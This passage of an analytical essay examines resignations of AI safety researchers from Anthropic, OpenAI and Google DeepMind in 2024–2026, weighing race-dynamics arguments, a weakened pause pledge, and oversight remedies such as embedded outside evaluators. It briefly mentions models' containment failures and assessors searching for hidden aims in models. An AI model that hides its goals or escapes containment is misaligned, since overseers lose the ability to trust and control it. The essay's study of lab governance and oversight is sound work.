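Zarkesh attributes the change to competitive pressure, and Anthropic's explanation supports him, since its argument is almost the same as his second and third steps. He did not have to guess at a hidden motive, though he and Anthropic disagree about whether the reasoning was sound.

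The new policy kept a weaker promise. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* repeats a line that Axios had quoted, under which Anthropic would delay a dangerous model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose a new model needs three months of extra safety work. If Anthropic is six months ahead, it can do the work and still be in front, so the policy requires it to wait. If it is one month ahead, the policy may allow it to continue. The promise therefore lapses when the race is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

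Anthropic has a serious defence. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model a month later, a pause would give the world very little extra time, and the world might lose the more careful company's influence. Changing a promise in public is also more honest than leaving it on paper and breaking it later.

But this defence leaves out a benefit of the old pledge, which gave employees, customers and governments a condition that did not depend on how Anthropic rated its competitors. The new pledge's exception depends on whether "we" believe that "we" have a significant lead, which outsiders cannot easily check. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, the change left people more dependent on trust in the company.

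### His other examples and the evidence against him

Zarkesh's second example of Anthropic backing away from a safety policy is its reversal of a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company does not keep a business customer's exchanges with its models. He does not explain why ending it counted as a safety measure, but presumably records help a company detect misuse. But customers have good reasons to want confidentiality, so the reversal could reflect respect for their privacy as well as fear of losing their business, which makes it much weaker evidence than the pledge.

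He also describes a long drift in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work to make models more powerful) at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He joined more than three years into this history, so he did not see its beginning. A change of strategy can also be a reasonable response to new facts. If competitors had moved faster than the founders expected, staying near the frontier would have required more capabilities research even if the founders' principles had not changed.

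Several of Anthropic's recent decisions count against a simple version of his argument, and he lists them himself. The company delayed a pretraining run, moved researchers to safety work, and had embedded external evaluators by late November. Each of these could reduce its lead. They are consistent with his claim, which is only that the bar for such decisions was high. But his argument may be hard to test, because it can explain both a broken commitment and a decision to give up some of the lead.

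Anthropic's sacrifices followed that summer's break-ins, and OpenAI had also halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August. Slowing down is less of a competitive disadvantage when a rival is slowing down too. The sacrifices would be stronger evidence against Zarkesh's argument if Anthropic had made them while OpenAI pressed ahead and nothing had gone wrong.

### The case for staying in the race

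Many thoughtful people accept the argument that a responsible lab must stay ahead. They reason that someone will build superintelligence whether or not Anthropic takes part, and that a careful developer is more likely to build it safely than a careless one. In their view, a company at the frontier can also study the most capable models, show competitors good practice, and be taken seriously by governments, and it would lose these advantages if it dropped out. Zarkesh agrees that a competitive position has "real value" and credits Anthropic with important precedents on safety and transparency, useful alignment research, and work on regulation.

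To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic gets to superintelligence first and 20% if a rival does. If Anthropic stays out, the chance is 20%. If it competes and has an even chance of winning, the average is 15%, so competing lowers the risk by five percentage points.

But an extra competitor may also make everyone hurry. If that adds six percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the average risk rises to 21%, and the world would have been safer without Anthropic. Whether Anthropic makes the world safer depends on how much safer it is than its rivals, how likely it is to win and how much it speeds up the others.

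Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up AI development a great deal. He says it pushed the frontier forward itself, pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and accelerated China through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. He doesn't estimate the size of these effects, which would be hard to do because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

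The company's opinion of its rivals also matters a great deal, because a lab that overestimates their recklessness will overestimate the value of its own work. If the true chance of catastrophe with a rival in front is 14% and not 20%, competing lowers the risk by only two percentage points, and a much smaller amount of hurry cancels the benefit.

Even if Anthropic has done more harm than good so far, that does not mean it should drop out now, because it would lose the influence it has gained without reversing the acceleration it has already caused. Zarkesh seems to accept this. He writes that Anthropic is in "an extraordinary position to positively influence" what happens next, and he does not ask his former colleagues to resign or the company to close. He objects to the belief that Anthropic has to be in front because other labs cannot be trusted.

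He has less confidence in leading by example. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports his view that demonstrating good standards may have little effect on competitors without trust and cooperation. That seems right for measures that would make a company lose its lead. Rivals can easily copy a format for safety reports, but they are unlikely to copy a delay unless they expect others to delay too.

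Coxon instead objects that the argument compares only racing with dropping out. He thinks the labs could also agree to slow down together, and wrote that rushing alignment should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". There are some signs that such an agreement is possible. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, and Amodei was among those who asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown.

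Anthropic can answer that it is competing while also arguing for common rules, and that a leading lab has more to offer in a negotiation than one that has fallen behind. This is a good reply to Coxon if competing does not damage the negotiations. Zarkesh believes it does, because the distrust that justifies racing also makes agreement harder.

Coxon's remark about a private company's Slack raises a further objection. Even if racing lowered the chance of catastrophe, a few hundred or thousand employees would be accepting an enormous risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Anthropic did not create that problem alone, and the public still would not be asked for its consent if Anthropic dropped out and OpenAI carried on. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for public control of all the labs than for leaving any one of them. It can still be a reason for an individual to leave,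 and Coxon described his decision partly in those terms, saying "I thought I can't be part of this anymore".

### Suspicion of competitors

Both men thought Anthropic had become too distrustful of others. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that this could help to justify pushing ahead. Eleven weeks later Zarkesh wrote of "dogmatic and hawkish views" towards competitors and China, which he believed had hampered cooperation within the United States and between countries. Zarkesh may have read Coxon's interview, so their agreement may not be fully independent, but he had been at Anthropic for nearly two years and had ample time to form the view himself.

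Other evidence confirms at least the dislike. When Amodei's message to his staff about the Pentagon leaked in March 2026, the journalist Alex Heath (2026) was struck by its "clear, abject disdain" for Altman.

Distrust of Altman may be useful to Anthropic and still be justified. Amodei had written down his distrust before Anthropic existed, so the company's need to justify its speed cannot have created it. Sutskever, who was no ally of Amodei's, later accused Altman of persistent lying. Coxon's own remark that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes also gives Anthropic a reason to worry about OpenAI winning. Zarkesh's argument is most useful for explaining why such a belief might not soften when the evidence changes.

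Amodei's confidence in Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also creates a difficulty for Anthropic, because if Hassabis is trustworthy, a Google lead would be less dangerous than an OpenAI lead and Anthropic would have less need to be first. Anthropic could reply that it cannot choose which rival would win if it fell behind.

Zarkesh thinks the evidence about OpenAI has begun to change, because the company has published its models' closely guarded perplexity losses. He calls this "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same. Such figures could help the labs agree on a pace, since they show roughly how quickly each company's base models are improving.

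He cautions that OpenAI may favour a limit based on perplexity because it expects to do well under one. He adds that perplexity is only a very rough guide to how much harm a model can do, since later training and safety filters change its behaviour a great deal. Shared tests of capability and alignment would be more direct, but they may be too difficult to run as it becomes harder to measure how models fail. Even with outside evaluators, an agreement would involve judgment calls and require each lab to trust the others to keep to its spirit.

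This puts Anthropic in an awkward position even if it has no bad motive. Any proposal will have real flaws, so the company will always have reasonable grounds for rejecting one that would make it lose its lead, and Zarkesh doubts that even its own staff could tell those grounds apart from competitive interest. Rejecting one flawed proposal would therefore prove little. Better evidence would be whether Anthropic publishes comparable figures of its own and whether it accepts an imperfect limit that might put OpenAI ahead.

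## Conduct, character and incentives compared across the cases

In 2026 researchers also began to leave Google DeepMind, a third frontier lab, because they distrusted the company. Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings. Alex Turner resigned in June after more than two years of AI safety work at DeepMind. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, he wrote that senior management had insisted Google would not sign the deal, and that when Google signed it he "couldn't stay at Google in good conscience". Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, reports that Turner had spent months urging stronger restrictions.

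Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October. Kirsch, an AI researcher, told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified work. Liguori, a research engineer, said the military work had made her question Google's commitment to ethical principles, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles. All three objected to military uses of AI rather than to Google's preparations for AGI, so they only marginally belong with the earlier cases.

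| Person | Company and date | Object of distrust | Acts named | Type of judgment | Personal cost | Later support or rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI, December 2020 | The leaders; Altman in private notes | None in interviews | Character | A senior post; he now runs a rival | Sutskever separately accused Altman of lying; Altman says he is honest |
| William Saunders | OpenAI, February 2024 | The company; the leaders' good faith | Security gaps; launch dates set before safety work | Conduct and incentives, some character | The job | Toner described similar haste |
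| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | The company; its leaders in one interview | No pivot to safety; the India test | Conduct, with some incentives | Risked at least 85% of his family's net worth | Reporting supports most of the India story; Microsoft denied it |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | The leaders' priorities | Too little computing power for his team | Conduct | The job; he joined Anthropic | Anonymous sources said the promised 20% never came |
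| Richard Ngo | OpenAI, November 2024 | Whether his work there would do good | None | Too general to classify | The job | Sutskever's deposition gave some detail on the board crisis |
| Todor Markov | OpenAI; declaration in April 2025 | Altman | A false denial about exit agreements | Character, from one act | Savings at risk if Musk won | Altman had signed related documents but says he did not know |
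| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | The advertising business | The first advertising tests | Incentives | The job | OpenAI says advertisements do not affect answers |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Senior management | Signing a deal after insisting it would not | Conduct | The job | Google says its agreements set conditions |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, about August 2026 | The company's effect on the world | Dropping the pledge to pause | Incentives | The job | Anthropic gave similar reasons; it later delayed a training run |
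| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Both companies he had worked for | The race itself | Incentives at Anthropic, carelessness at OpenAI | Unvested Anthropic equity | Colleagues confirmed the fear but not his verdict |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | The culture | Two containment failures | Culture and incentives | The job | OpenAI shelved a launch the same week |
| Andreas Kirsch | Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Governance and oversight | Classified contracts | Conduct | The job | Google defends its contract reviews |
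| Sofia Liguori | Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Commitment to ethical principles | Military contracts | Conduct, some character | The job | As for Kirsch |

### Whether the complaints changed after 2024

Among those who left OpenAI in 2024, Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike complained mainly about priorities and safeguards, and Ngo about unanswered questions. The leaders' character was a lesser complaint, raised in Saunders's doubts about their good faith and in the word "honestly" in his letter with Kokotajlo. The blunt charges of dishonesty, all about Altman or the people around him, came from Amodei and Markov, who both made them publicly in 2025, and from Sutskever's deposition that October. The people who left Anthropic in 2026 did so because of the race, though the evidence for this comes from only two people.

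Complaints about incentives predate 2026. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024 after more than six years. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) quotes his argument that AI companies do not give safety enough attention by default, partly because their private interests differ from society's. Brundage added that companies find it hard to make credible safety commitments or verify one another's, which encourages them to cut corners. He does not belong in the table because he accused nobody at OpenAI and had even taken comments on a draft from Altman. He did complain that the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish, which supports Kokotajlo's account of a "chilling effect".

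Differences between the leaders explain part of the contrast. Zarkesh vouches for Amodei's motives, whereas several people who dealt with Altman came to doubt his word independently of one another. But Altman still ran OpenAI in 2026, and neither Hitzig nor Robinson complained about his honesty.

The people who left also had different jobs. Most of the 2024 group worked on safety or governance, so they had to ask executives for computing power or stricter release rules, and they saw how the executives responded. Coxon and Zarkesh had mostly trained models or built research infrastructure, so they probably had fewer such dealings with executives. Blaming incentives is also attractive because it is kind to one's colleagues and oneself. OpenAI's non-disparagement clause might explain some silence before May 2024, but it doesn't explain why the 2026 statements were gentler about individuals,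 because the company had dropped the clause from its standard paperwork by then.

The intensified race probably matters more than any of this. By September 2026 Amodei and Altman were both saying in public that the industry should pace itself. A chief executive who keeps warning about a danger is hard to accuse of ignoring it, so the more natural question is why his company carries on anyway. This is a guess from 13 cases, and the three from DeepMind do not fit it well because they concern particular contracts.

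### Good reasons that are hard to pass on

A researcher can have good grounds for distrust without one decisive act as evidence. For example, an executive cancels a review meeting, customers hear a launch date before the tests are finished, and a question at an all-hands meeting gets a vague answer. Each incident has an innocent explanation. After two years of similar incidents, those explanations may no longer be convincing, but a list of the incidents would look petty in a resignation letter.

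Confidentiality often prevents former employees from publishing the details that would persuade outsiders. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the outside group that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and nothing in writing, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. It says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They did not resign, so their cases are not lost-confidence statements. But whichever side is right, the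 firings give anyone who saw them a reason to keep specifics out of a farewell post.

People who have worked for a manager for years can often tell when "we'll look into it" means no, even if they can't explain how they know or prove it to a stranger, but they can also share a mistaken view. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report based on Business Insider, says that Zarkesh used to describe Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind" and now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. He still says he had reasons to fear that OpenAI was careless about some risks. His change of mind shows that knowing a lab well and spending every day with people who share a view can make that view feel better supported than it is.

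### What a company can and cannot answer

General distrust is unfair to a company in one respect, because the company may not be able to publish anything that would answer it. Mrinank Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic is not in the table because he blamed no one, but it shows the problem. He wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", without saying what the pressures were or who gave way to them. Landymore calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. Anthropic could hardly prove that its staff faced no such pressure.

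Companies and their leaders give better answers to specific charges. Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 because he had concluded that it broke copyright law when it trained its models. OpenAI replied that fair use protected its training, an argument that a court can accept or reject. Amodei also responded in detail when Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed nine of the company's acts and statements that seemed inconsistent with its professed caution. As thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei disputed parts of the list and countered with costly decisions of his own, such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He added that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them. This makes character hard to judge, because someone who has decided that a leader is insincere can explain away almost any good deed.

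Distrust may also reflect what a person already believed about the technology, and a sceptic could say this of Kokotajlo. The objection is weaker for Hitzig, who wrote about advertising, and for the DeepMind researchers, who wrote about military contracts.

Landymore adds that such resignations can be advertisements for the person leaving or for a new start-up. That suspicion fits people who later founded or joined a competitor better than it fits Kokotajlo. At a Stanford event in November, a professor asked Coxon why he had kept his OpenAI shares, and he replied, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He also said he was not sure that leaving had been right, because he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research.

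Most of these objections concern what outsiders should believe. A researcher can change jobs without evidence that would convince a stranger, just as a patient can change doctors without it. But she needs such evidence if she wants a regulator, a board or her former colleagues to act on her judgment.

### How much one statement should count

Invented numbers can show how much these statements should change an outsider's view. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's leaders are unreliable, and that a lost-confidence statement is three times as likely if they are. Her starting odds that they are unreliable are 3 to 7. One statement triples them to 9 to 7, or a chance of about 56%. Two more statements, each tripling the odds again, bring them to 81 to 7, or about 92%.

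The 92% is correct only if the three people reached their views independently. If they are all repeating an impression that spread around the office, the second and third statements add nothing, and she should stay at about 56%. If each of those two statements is 1.5 times as likely if the leaders are unreliable as if they are reliable, she should end at about 74%.

The same arithmetic applies to the small observations that one researcher collects. If each is 1.3 times as likely if the leaders are unreliable as if they are reliable, one observation raises her belief that they are unreliable from 30% to 36%, and ten independent ones raise it to about 86%. The observations are rarely independent, though, because someone who has begun to dislike an executive will interpret the next ambiguous remark less charitably.

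In the real cases, Kokotajlo's and Saunders's judgments are less independent than their separate resignations suggest, since they wrote a letter together and both cited the India test. Agreement between Amodei and Sutskever is stronger evidence because they had been on opposite sides of a quarrel. Robinson had his own evidence from 12 launches, but he was not judging in isolation, since he wrote in an essay quoted by Mint that he agreed with "other recently departed staff" about the industry's lack of care.

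Publicity does not make a statement stronger evidence either. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's had drawn 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon may have set off what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views does not help readers judge whether a warning is true.

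### The people who said nothing

People who kept their trust in the leadership mostly stayed, or left without commenting on it. Ignoring them can badly distort the outsider's estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 people leave the lab, and that each has a 2% chance of publishing a lost-confidence statement if the leaders are reliable and a 6% chance, still three times as high, if they are not. If exactly one of the 50 publishes a statement, the outsider should lower her estimate of the probability that the leaders are unreliable from 30% to about 14%, because she would have expected about three statements from a lab with unreliable leaders.

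That calculation assumes the other 49 were free to speak. They were not free to do so under OpenAI's old exit agreements, so their silence was very weak evidence that they had no complaints. The agreements therefore also hurt OpenAI, because it could not credibly cite all the people who had left without complaining.

Other pressures remain after such a clause is removed. The three researchers OpenAI fired warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and some current and former Google staff told the BBC that talking publicly about military work could damage their careers. News coverage also leaves people out. Alberto argues in *The Singularity Paradox* that reporters follow people who move from one AI company to another and overlook those who leave the industry for good. He believes there are many people like Coxon, but a count would be needed to show this.

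The existing counts, such as Kokotajlo's of OpenAI's AGI safety staff, show how many people left but not why. If Saunders, Leike and Kokotajlo himself were all among the original 30 staff in his count, at least 10% of the group had lost confidence in leadership. The true share could be several times higher, since some of the other 27, including people who stayed, may have felt the same and kept quiet. Judging whether OpenAI was unusual would also require the same figure for similar teams at other labs.

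The July 2026 open letter on slowing AI development does not measure distrust either. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, so employees could have signed because they agreed with their leaders. Staff surveys would be more useful. Anthropic has run at least one internal survey, in which, according to a Telegraph report that Landymore cites, employees worried that AI would make them irrelevant, which is a concern about jobs. An annual anonymous survey on whether staff at several labs trust their leaders to act responsibly near AGI would provide the missing base rate if the results were published.

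### What would address each complaint

A claim about leaders' conduct calls for disclosure and an investigation by someone who can see the records. OpenAI took a step toward this on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will examine parts of its training, testing and monitoring from inside the company. Altman had promised in September to give such evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but points out that they are short pilots, that the assessors cannot read the company's Slack, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments.

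That last omission matters a great deal for the claims in the table. Leike's complaint raised the question of whether OpenAI had given his team the computing power it promised, and Kokotajlo's raised the question of whether a safety board had approved a test. An assessor looking for hidden aims in a model will not learn the answer to either. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI also cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused.

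If a leader is dishonest, more statements from him will not help, so the board needs to be able to check what he says and, if necessary, replace him for good. OpenAI's board failed to make its removal of Sam Altman last in 2023. Toner's discovery about the safety panel suggests a less drastic measure, which is to have safety reviewers send their records directly to the board. This would limit the harm a dishonest chief executive could do and protect an honest one from false accusations.

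Employees can also apply pressure. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that labs fear their staff will come to see them as the "bad guys", because that would make it harder to keep and hire good people. He therefore wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to quit publicly. Distrust between companies may need a gentler approach. Zarkesh hopes Amodei and Altman will spend more time talking to each other, which is an easy way to test a low opinion formed partly from what colleagues say.

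A judgment that incentives are the problem calls for outside rules that bind every lab, because neither a new chief executive nor a better board removes the pressure to race. But the labs help to write those rules. In autumn 2026 critics attacked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the bill as Wiblin describes it, the federal government could halt a training run only if the commerce secretary personally took the case to a single court in Washington and proved that the danger was imminent and that no less restrictive measure would work. Each order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also have overridden most of the main state laws on AI safety.

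Wiblin sees why Anthropic would not want to give wide discretion to an administration that had been hostile to it. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better but blamed communication, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws. The draft would have left the company largely free to decide when to stop, the arrangement Saunders and Coxon had objected to, but it does not prove that Anthropic wanted to protect its own position. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, so that a halt would not depend on one federal official's willingness to ask for it.
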